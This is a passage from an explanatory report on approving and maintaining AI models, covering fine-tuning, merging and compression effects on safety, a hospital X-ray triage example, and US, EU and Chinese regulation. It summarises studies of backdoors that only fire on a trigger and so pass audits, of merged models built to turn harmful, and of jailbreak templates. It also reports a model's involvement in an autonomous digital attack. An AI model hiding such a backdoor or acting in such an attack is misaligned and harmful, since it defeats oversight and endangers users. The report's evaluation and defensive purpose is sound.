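| Compressing the weights | The precision of most weights | No |
| Compressing the model's working memory | The precision of intermediate results while the model runs | Yes |
| New instructions or tools | The model's input and its possible actions | Yes |

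In three of the six rows, the fingerprint check succeeds even though the system may behave differently, so the hospital should also record any added weights, the instructions, the tools and the server settings.

### How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues gave early evidence of this problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, then gave both models 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of responses with the worst rating rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally weakened safety more.

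More recent models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B in five passes over 100 harmless Alpaca examples. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 6.2 to 75.4 per cent. Training the model on 256 more safety examples beforehand reduced the rate to zero, but the same harmless fine-tuning then raised it to 85.7 per cent.

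The damaged models seem to have kept most of what they need to refuse. When the researchers copied the final layer's internal signals from the safe model into the damaged one, they restored 96.9 per cent of the original preference for starting with a refusal. Fine-tuning on ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to zero. Repair therefore seems to need little data, although a perfect score on one set of requests doesn't show that the repaired model would resist a jailbreak.

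This fine-tuning also lowered Llama's score on a test of general knowledge from 68.6 to 55.0 per cent, so a developer who ran only ordinary tests would have noticed that something was wrong. With LoRA, the score was still 68.2 per cent after 100 examples, and harmful compliance was only 2.4 per cent. After 5,000 examples, harmful compliance had reached 44.8 per cent, but the general knowledge score was still 65.3 per cent, so a developer could easily overlook the damage.

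*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), from the National Research Council Canada, reports more reassuring results. The researchers used LoRA to train four models on tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics and science questions. Safety tended to get worse during the first two passes through the data and then recover. Both models with 8 billion weights finished about as safe as they started, and only the smallest model became more harmful on average.

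The data may explain why the results differ. Training on Alpaca rewards a model for following all kinds of instructions, unlike training on a set of mathematics problems. But the two teams also used different requests, judges and training settings, so nobody can tell from these results which of these differences mattered.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that, after training on multiple-choice questions, some models answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Someone should read a sample of the responses before concluding that a model has become dangerous.

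The size of a change to a model's weights is a poor guide to how much it harms safety. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless examples in several languages raised the rate of unsafe answers in Korean by 14.1 percentage points, according to an automatic judge. Random changes of the same size had no detectable effect. In another test, fine-tuning made a model better at summarising news but also raised the rate of unsafe answers in Korean by 4.5 points. Developers therefore need to repeat the safety tests even when the update is small or the model gets better at its task.

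Several studies have compared medical language models with the general models they were built from. On *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety in conversation, Qwen3-8B scored 5.60 for safety and a medical version of it scored 4.50. The gap was wider for the 32-billion-parameter versions, at 6.40 and 4.85. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B with a medically fine-tuned version, which did worse on all six safety measures, including handling contradictions and treating demographic groups alike. But in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), the medical model UltraMedical was safer than its base model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. On this evidence, medical fine-tuning often makes a model less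 safe, but not always.

### Merged models

The same harmless skill can affect the safety of different base models differently. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) merged a mathematics skill into three language models and gave them 400 harmful requests. Before merging, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 17 per cent, Qwen2.5-7B with 20 per cent and Mistral-7B with 48 per cent. Merging made Mistral less safe. It appeared to make Llama and Qwen safer, but most of the apparent improvement came from how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text.

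A difference between Llama and Qwen appeared when the researchers rewrote the requests with six public jailbreak templates. The merged Qwen models then complied with 66 to 76 per cent of the requests, and the merged Llama models with 22 to 24 per cent. Much of Qwen's weakness came from its base model, since a different attack doubled the unmerged model's compliance rate from 24 to 48 per cent. An approval test that uses only a fixed list of plain requests could miss this weakness both before and after the merge.

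Approving models separately before merging them is not enough either. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that an attacker can prepare models that behave safely on their own but, once merged, give harmful responses up to 85.4 per cent of the time.

### Compressed models

Compression can make a model less safe without making its writing worse, though developers often assume that a compressed model that still writes well is as safe as before. Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of model and precision in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate fell by between 12 and 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two common ways of compressing a model to 4 bits, and none were 8-bit versions.

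Compression can also make a model refuse more. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) gave 400 jailbreak prompts to Llama-3.2-3B and a 4-bit copy. The original complied with 45.0 per cent and the copy with 34.8 per cent. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so its judgement had not improved. A 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction. When given the first words of a compliant answer, it produced harmful content 24.2 per cent of the time, compared with 18.0 per cent for the original. Another widely used 4-bit format had no significant effect on either model, so the number of bits doesn't predict the result.

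Compression can also introduce bias. According to *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), compression to 3 bits led to stereotyped answers on 6 to 21 per cent of the test items that had drawn unbiased answers at full precision.

An operator can also compress a language model's working memory, the intermediate results it stores while it reads and writes. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that this made some models stop refusing harmful requests, and that the problem did not show up in a standard measure of text quality. A Qwen model failed at 6 bits, while a Gemma model failed only at 2. Since this is a server setting, a technician who wants to save money could change it after approval without changing the weights file.

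### When robustness survives adaptation

An X-ray classifier can lose its resistance to adversarial examples when it is adapted, but some of that resistance can be preserved. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) hardened an image network on CIFAR-100, then retrained only its last layer on ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10. The adapted network correctly classified 17.7 per cent of adversarial photographs, although the retraining included none. The attacker could change each pixel by up to about 3 per cent of the brightness range. A network adapted in the same way from a base that had not been hardened classified none correctly.

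In a hardened network, small changes to the pixels have less effect on the features that the early layers pick out, so a new last layer that uses those features is also more robust. In experiments, robustness held when researchers retrained only the last few layers, but dropped suddenly as they retrained more.

Freezing also limits how well a network can learn the new task. As a compromise, Shafahi and colleagues retrained the whole network with a penalty for moving away from the hardened features:

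total loss = error on the new task + λ × distance between the old and new features.

| Method | Correct on unaltered photographs | Correct on adversarial photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network, almost no penalty (λ = 0.0000001) | 89.1% | 0.6% |
| Whole network, λ = 0.001 | 86.2% | 4.7% |
| Whole network, λ = 0.005 | 79.4% | 17.6% |
| Whole network, λ = 0.1 | 73.4% | 18.6% |
| Last layer only, the rest frozen | 72.1% | 17.7% |

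A developer who tested only on unaltered photographs would choose the first row and lose almost all the hardening. With λ at 0.005, the network was as robust as the frozen one and about seven points more accurate.

The robustness that transfers is modest, well below the 45.8 per cent from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 itself. Transfer works best between similar tasks. When the researchers hardened a network on half the categories of CIFAR-100 and retrained its last layer, it scored 25.2 per cent on the same categories and 15.9 per cent on the other half. Freezing gave the best balance of accuracy and robustness when they had few images per category. With more images, adversarial training during fine-tuning made the network more robust.

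*Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) also concludes that high robustness still requires adversarial training during fine-tuning. Searching for each harmful change in one step instead of several cut the training time to a quarter and lowered robustness by an average of 0.4 to 1.4 points, depending on the size of the attack.

*Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) reports that adversarial fine-tuning of an unhardened base often gives poor results, partly because the model starts to learn the new task only late in training. This may explain why, in the comparison of 40 models described earlier, an ordinary base overtook the hardened ones only after longer fine-tuning. A hospital with a few thousand X-rays and a small computing budget should start from a hardened base and freeze most of it.

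### A procedure for adapting the model

Before adapting the model, the hospital should run the approval tests on its own computers and save the result for every case. It should also agree with the authority on how much worse the adapted model is allowed to perform. If they set this limit afterwards, they may be tempted to choose one that the model already meets.

The hospital then retrains just the last layer and unfreezes earlier layers only if the model isn't accurate enough. If it unfreezes them, it should include adversarial X-rays in the training, add a penalty like the one above, or do both.

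For a language model, the equivalent is to mix examples of refusals into the fine-tuning data. When Qi and colleagues added 250 such examples to Alpaca, the rate of the most harmful responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 31.8 to 21.8 per cent, which was still four times the rate before fine-tuning. With 1,000 examples, it was 22.1 per cent. Guo and colleagues had much better results when they added refusals after the harmless fine-tuning, but they used different models, so a developer may need to try both methods.

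Next, the hospital should put the model into the form in which it will run, including any compression, before repeating the approval tests. For a language model, the final form includes its instructions. The unmodified GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of response to between 0 and 5.5 per cent of the same test requests, depending on the instructions and wording. Tools need their own tests because they can expose a model to hijacking that the original tests did not cover.

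The hospital or the authority must also search for backdoors again, because fine-tuning can activate a dormant one, as in the *Poison-then-Hide* attack, and the fine-tuning data can plant a new one. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the most harmful kind of response to 63.3 per cent of requests that contained a trigger, but to only 4.2 per cent of requests without it. The model would therefore have looked safe in an audit that didn't use the trigger.

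The tests for a language model should include harmless requests that sound alarming, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect safety score. In *SafeTune*, a software library for measuring and repairing safety loss after fine-tuning, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) average refusal rates over seven sets of harmful requests and report refusals of harmless ones separately. They argue that whoever fine-tuned the model is usually in the best position to measure the loss, because it exists only in the adapted model.

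### Comparing the two models case by case

As an illustration, suppose the authority's tests include 2,000 fixed X-rays that the approved model can already sort. The approved version fails on 10 of them and the hospital's adapted version fails on 34, so accuracy falls only slightly, from 99.5 to 98.3 per cent.

| | Adapted model correct | Adapted model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved model correct | 1,960 | 30 | 1,990 |
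| Approved model fails | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 1,966 | 34 | 2,000 |

The adapted model has repaired 6 failures and introduced 30. The 1,964 cases on which the models agree say nothing about which is better. If the two were equally good, each of the other 36 cases would be as likely to favour one model as the other, like tosses of a fair coin. McNemar's test measures how far the result is from an even split:

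(30 − 6)² / (30 + 6) = 576 / 36 = 16.

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. The exact probability of a chance split at least as uneven as 30 to 6 is about 1 in 14,000, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The test doesn't measure how much harm the change would do. The adapted model fails on 24 more X-rays out of 2,000, or 1.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of about 0.6 to 1.8 per cent. If the hospital takes 20,000 similar X-rays a year, it should expect about 240 extra failures a year. A radiologist should look at all 30 new failures in the test. If 25 of them came from a portable scanner that hardly appears in the hospital's training data, the hospital would know to add more X-rays from that scanner.

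Some new failures are normal after any change. Kaya compared Llama-3.2-3B with a nearly identical 8-bit copy, and the judge's verdict changed on 10.1 per cent of prompts. The changes went in both directions and almost cancelled out. The hospital could likewise test a trivially altered copy of its model to learn how many verdicts change for no important reason.

Suppose the hospital freezes more layers and tests the model again on 2,000 fresh X-rays of the same kind. It finds 9 new failures and 5 repairs. McNemar's statistic is 16/14, or about 1.1, which is not good evidence that the adapted model is worse. But failures rose by 0.2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent range from −0.2 to almost 0.6. If the hospital and the authority agreed on a limit of 0.5 points, the model does not yet pass, because the top of the range is above the limit. With 4,000 cases and the same proportions, the top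 of the range would fall to 0.46 points and the model would pass.

Small numbers of failures need particular care. Five new failures and no repairs would happen by chance about 6 per cent of the time, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. If all five involved collapsed lungs, the hospital should still find out why before it uses the model.

### When a change needs fresh review

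The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices get some changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which it reviews together with the device. Its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effects they may have. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission for each one. The guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

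The supplier of a triage system might plan to retrain it every year on X-rays from the same makes of scanner and release the new version only if it passes the 2,000-case comparison. Retraining the system to read brain scans would fall outside this plan. The FDA would be approving a method of producing weights that do not yet exist, so the agreed tests and limits matter even more than for a fixed version.

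The European Union's AI Act similarly requires a new assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. It defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented in the original assessment do not count. Anyone other than the provider who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties. A hospital that bought a triage system and retrained it in a way the provider had not planned for could therefore become responsible for its compliance.

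Most of these duties do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or education, and 2 August 2028 for those in products already covered by EU safety law. The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so a major retraining could end the exemption.

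The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, and these have applied since August 2025. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission said that a developer who modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

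This threshold is a poor measure of how much a model's safety has changed. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens. If the Alpaca examples average 300 tokens, five passes through 100 of them come to 150,000 tokens, about one hundred-millionth of the original training. That fine-tuning removed most of the model's refusals, yet a developer who did the same would stay far below the threshold. A high-risk system built on the modified model would still have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems once they apply.

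## Granting, maintaining and withdrawing approval

Once the tests are complete, the health authority decides whether hospitals may build on its image model, and later whether the hospital may use its adapted version on patients. Each decision covers one set of weights and rests on the evidence available that day. New attacks, scanners and model versions can make an approval out of date, so the authority also has to maintain it and be able to withdraw it quickly.

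### What an approval should record

A registry entry that gives only a model's name and the word "approved" is of little use to a hospital. This invented entry for the base model shows what the hospital needs to know.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact version | Rowan 3.1, with a fingerprint for each of its 14 files |
| Permitted use | Base for systems that reorder lists of chest X-rays from patients aged 16 or over |
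| Uses not permitted | Children, other parts of the body, or any diagnosis without a radiologist |
| Tests and results | Missed 5 of 280 emergencies in adults and 4 of 20 in children. Wrong on 22% of X-rays altered by up to 1% of the brightness range. Two backdoor searches, on the model and on three fine-tuned copies, found nothing |
| Known weaknesses | Less accurate with portable scanners. Relies partly on chest drains. Developer has not released the training data |
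| Required safeguards | System can only read X-rays and reorder the list. A radiologist checks 20 X-rays from the bottom of the list every day. Each adapted version needs its own approval |
| Person responsible | Dr Helen Marsh (deputy: Paul Odell), either of whom can suspend the model at any hour |
| Approved and expires | 1 March 2027 to 29 February 2028 |
| Suspend if | Anyone confirms a backdoor, or the hospitals together miss more than 4% of emergencies in a quarter |
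| Status | Approved |

The authority based the permitted uses on the test results. The model missed 1.8 per cent of emergencies in adults, with a 95 per cent range of about 0.6 to 4.1 per cent. It missed 20 per cent in children, but with only 20 cases the true rate could be anywhere from 6 to 44 per cent. The authority therefore excluded children from the permitted uses.

The entry names a person who can suspend the model at any hour, because a committee that meets once a month can't. It has an expiry date so that the approval doesn't last until somebody objects. The authority should start the renewal tests several months before that date, because a late report could otherwise cause every hospital to lose its system on the same day.

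The miss rate covers all ten hospitals together because small numbers produce false alarms. Suppose the true rate is 2 per cent and each hospital sees 100 emergencies a quarter. Each hospital then has about a 5 per cent chance of missing five or more, which would put it above 4 per cent. The chance that at least one of the ten does so in a given quarter is about 40 per cent, and staff would soon stop taking the alarm seriously. Together the hospitals see 1,000 emergencies and would miss about 20 on average, and they would almost never miss more than 40 by chance. One hospital with five misses should still investigate, since the fault may be in its own scanner or adapted version.

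### Keeping an approval up to date

The authority needs a list of every system built on the model, with the fingerprint of each adapted version and the telephone number of someone who can switch the system off. The list has to include indirect descendants, which made up most of the IBM model family that Laufer and colleagues mapped.

Hospitals and researchers also need a place to report flaws, and the authority needs a way to warn everyone on the list. A useful notice identifies the affected files by fingerprint, lists the affected uses and explains what to do in the meantime. If someone has found a backdoor's trigger, the authority should send it to the hospitals privately at first, because attackers could learn how to use it from a public notice. The hospitals can then search their stored X-rays for signs that someone has already used it.

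New attacks can make old tests incomplete even when the model has not changed. For example, an authority that approved a model before Jin and colleagues described dormant backdoors would probably have searched only the released weights for backdoors. It should now fine-tune that model and search the fine-tuned versions too, as it would for a new candidate. This is practical only if it has kept the exact model files, the test images and the programs that ran the tests.

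### Withdrawing a model in an emergency

Withdrawing approval can also cause harm. If the flaw affects only images from portable scanners, the authority can stop the system from ranking those images and leave the rest of the service running. If the authority finds a backdoor that works on any image, it should suspend the model everywhere.

Suspending a model is safer if the authority sends a signed notice and a manager at each hospital starts the fallback before switching the system off. It would be quickest for every hospital's system to check the registry each minute and stop if the status changes, but then anyone who broke into the registry, or a clerk who edited the wrong entry, could stop all ten systems at once. The signed notice takes some minutes longer, which is acceptable for a triage list but might not be for a system that steers a vehicle.

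The hospital also has to know that its fallback works. Suppose 40 X-rays are waiting, a radiologist reads one every three minutes, and the most urgent is equally likely to be anywhere in the queue. If the triage system is working, the radiologist reads the most urgent X-ray first, but if the radiologist has to read them in order of arrival, it waits about an hour on average. The hospital may therefore need a second radiologist on call, and it can only find out whether that person can arrive in time by practising, perhaps by running one shift each quarter without the system.

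Going back to the previous version of the model is quick and helps if the latest update introduced the flaw, but not if both versions came from the same poisoned base.

A developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. After the authority withdraws a model's approval, copies remain on laptops, in backups and inside other people's fine-tuned models, so the authority should keep the model's entry in its registry, marked as withdrawn and with the reason. If it deleted the entry, new staff might think nobody had examined the model.

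### Frozen versions and automatic updates

Test results still apply to a frozen version because its files are the ones the authority tested, but any flaws that people discover later also remain in it. Automatic updates bring fixes sooner, but each one leaves the hospital running a model that the authority has never tested. The fine-tuning experiments showed that even a small change to the weights can undo a model's safety training.

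The conflict is milder for code than for weights. If the library that loads the model has a security hole, the hospital can install the fix on a test machine, run 2,000 stored X-rays and compare the scores with the old ones. If they match to several decimal places, the old accuracy results almost certainly still apply, and the hospital can put the fix into use the same day. New weights will give different scores, so the hospital has to repeat the approval tests. Until they are finished, it can protect the old version by measures such as restricting who can submit images.

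Customers who buy access to a model on a company's servers have a harder time detecting changes, because they can't fingerprint the weights and the company might change the model without renaming it. They can ask for a contract that guarantees a dated version and advance notice of changes, and they can send the same test inputs every day to see whether the answers change. By the 3/n rule, about 300 unrelated test inputs give a 95 per cent chance of noticing an update that alters 1 per cent of answers. Comparing individual answers works only if the unchanged model always gives the same answer to the same input. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so customers have to compare how often these models give each kind of answer.

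### The US national security memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directs US defence and intelligence agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers. They may customise a product or build their own where security or the mission makes a commercial one unsuitable.

The memorandum gave the agencies 120 days to change their purchasing rules so they could adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several vendors. In the same period, they had to start joint exchanges of data and models for shared missions. They also had to submit standard methods for testing AI systems and for sustaining high-security ones.

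The model exchanges could become something like the shared repository Lohn proposed in 2021. But the memorandum does not specify which tests a model must pass to enter an exchange, or whether its place there expires. It does require AI systems to be tested across the agencies more generally, so these rules may come in the test methods.

The deadline was 3 October 2026. Outsiders can't easily judge what the agencies have delivered, because the memorandum lets the agencies classify the test methods and does not require them to announce the exchanges.

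The memorandum requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or "materially modify" a system that a mission depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. A vendor therefore can't replace the weights without approval, which helps keep the test results applicable to the model in use. But the memorandum does not define a material change. Compressing a language model's working memory requires changing only a server setting, yet it made some models stop refusing harmful requests. Contracts should list changes like this one instead of letting the vendor decide whether they are material.

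The same clause affects emergency withdrawal. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), summarizes it as no "kill switches" for vendors. He also reads the policy as requiring agencies to be able to cut a system off as soon as it goes wrong. So if a vendor discovers a backdoor in its own model, it has to tell the agency, and someone there has to act. This division of power is reasonable in wartime, but it works only if the vendor is required to report flaws promptly and the agency has someone on duty who can respond.

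An agency can also lose a model for reasons unrelated to its quality. According to Nguyen, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred using its model for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors. Buying from several vendors, as the memorandum requires, gives some protection, provided the agency has already tested the replacement.

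Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the memorandum, and his main doubt is whether the administration will follow it. Nguyen argues that a standard is only as good as the means of checking it, and he wants Congress to fund independent evaluation and write the testing requirements into law.

### Open-weight models in civilian agencies

In July 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises US civilian agencies on security, published a guide to open-source software, most of which concerns maintenance. According to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software*, agencies should keep an inventory of the components they use, watch for new vulnerabilities, install fixes as soon as practical and replace components that their developers no longer support.

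The guide treats AI models as a special case. An agency can judge an open-source program by reading its source code, but a developer can release a model under an open-source licence and keep the training data private. According to a passage of the guide quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security*, the licences don't require enough transparency for an agency to judge whether such a model is trustworthy. If an agency can't find out how a developer trained a model, CISA advises it to treat the model as proprietary software with incomplete provenance and to manage the risk more strictly.

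This sound advice corrects a common misunderstanding, since publishing weights is closer to publishing a finished program than its source code. With the weights, an approving body can still search and harden the model. A sensible registry would accept open-weight models but record what the developer has not disclosed, as in the entry for Rowan.

The advice on fixes is harder to apply to models. A software fix may change a few lines that a programmer can read, but a model's developer usually issues a whole new set of weights, and nobody can tell by reading them what else has changed.

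### The White House review of new models

The US government also reviews some of the most capable models before release. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, set up the process. Officials use a classified set of tests to measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

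Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out any compulsory licence or clearance. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

Officials showed companies the detailed framework on 4 August without publishing it. According to Axios's *Scoop* (2026), it covered models that were closed-source, state of the art and a national security risk, but did not clearly define the last two terms. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials asked for models as close to release as possible, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). That is good practice for any approving body, because results from a half-trained version may not apply to the finished one.

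The White House's plans for open-weight models changed within days. The framework left them out, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) noted that they did not yet match the best US models. But at the same meeting, officials told companies they were considering adding open models (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). By 13 August the White House was preparing to include open models once they reach the frontier, according to a WIRED report cited in PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so it is hard for outsiders to check whether the change took effect.

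A strong argument for including open models is that a company can't restrict access to weights that thousands of people have downloaded. If it finds a dangerous ability in a closed model after release, it can still restrict access, but for an open model, a review before release is the last chance to prevent the harm. The argument for leaving open models out is that less capable models pose less of this risk, and a review takes their developers time.

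The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted to see "all" AI models, but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres assess models and that government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money.

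In September, six large AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Good audits could give an approving body better evidence of how a developer works, but they would not be enough on their own to approve a particular version for use in a hospital.

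The White House review is meant to find out how much a model could help someone attack computers. A model that gives attackers no help could still read X-rays badly, so the review would not show that a model is fit for medical work. A hospital manager might reasonably assume otherwise, because the executive order also tells officials to help rural hospitals and local utilities obtain covered models for cyber defence.

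### Compulsory schemes outside the United States

According to a summary by CGTN (2026), the European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for high-risk systems and requires developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety and report incidents. As adopted in 2024, the Act limits certificates from outside assessors to five years for AI in products such as medical devices and four years for stand-alone high-risk systems. An assessor can suspend or withdraw a certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements. Five years is a long time in AI, so continued monitoring matters more than the expiry date.

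China has come closer to a national list of approved base models. In *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, published in February 2024, its cybersecurity standards committee instructed companies offering a public service built on somebody else's base model to use one already filed with the authorities. Developers must submit a security assessment to file a model, and much of it concerns whether the model's output breaks Chinese rules on content. A place on the list is therefore weak evidence that a model is accurate enough for medicine.

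### How an approval can mislead

An approval may cover the service that hosts a model rather than the model itself. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses the security of cloud services for US government agencies, including who can log in, how the provider encrypts data and how it deals with vulnerabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available to agencies through a FedRAMP-authorised version of ChatGPT. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that one of the models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack only weeks earlier.

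A provider can store an agency's documents securely while the model it hosts gives wrong answers or behaves dangerously as an agent. A hospital that sends patient records to an outside service should insist on this kind of security, but it still has to test the model.

Staff can also use an approved model in ways that nobody tested. A hospital with Rowan on its adult wards might start using it for children one weekend when the paediatric radiologist is ill. The software would show no sign of a problem, even though the model misses perhaps one in five emergencies in children. The hospital can prevent this by setting the system to reject X-rays from patients under 16, which is more reliable than an instruction in a manual. National security agencies may face the same temptation, because NSPM-11 directs them to make adapted technologies available for multiple missions where possible. Sharing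 a model between missions saves money only if the new mission resembles the old one or somebody pays for new tests.

An approved list can fall behind as well. If a registry takes a year to admit a model, its users will always be working with models at least a year old, and some of them will quietly use newer ones without approval. Those users then get neither the authority's tests nor its warnings.

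### Whether approval should be faster

NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed AI adoption. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. Nguyen disagrees and thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards.

The case for speed is strongest when the new model would save lives. Let g be the number of missed emergencies that a better model would prevent each quarter, t the length of the review in quarters, q the chance that the review catches a serious flaw, and H the number of emergencies that such a flaw would cause hospitals to miss before anyone noticed it. The review prevents more harm than the delay causes if

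qH > gt.

Suppose the ten hospitals see 1,000 emergencies a quarter and a new model would cut the miss rate from 2 to 1 per cent, so g is 10. If q is 5 per cent and H is 300, then qH is 15. A review that takes a year would prevent 15 missed emergencies, but the delay would cause 40. If the review found the same flaws in two months, the delay would cause about 7. These figures are illustrative, but they show that an authority can do harm by being slow, even if every test it runs is worthwhile.

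Nobody knows g without testing. The developer may have measured the new model's 1 per cent miss rate on X-rays much like its training data. If the new model is really no better than the old one, the delay does no harm. H may also be far larger than 300 if an attacker has planted a backdoor and waits for the worst moment to use it. If H is 3,000, even the year-long review is worthwhile.

The authority can often avoid the choice by shortening the review without dropping any tests. It can keep the test images, computers and staff ready instead of assembling them for each candidate. Hospitals can run the new model in the background, where it ranks every X-ray but doesn't affect the list, and compare its rankings with the radiologists' findings. If the model does well, one hospital can adopt it first while the other nine wait. An ordinary flaw would then reach about a tenth as many patients before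 someone noticed it, but an attacker might wait until all ten hospitals had switched.
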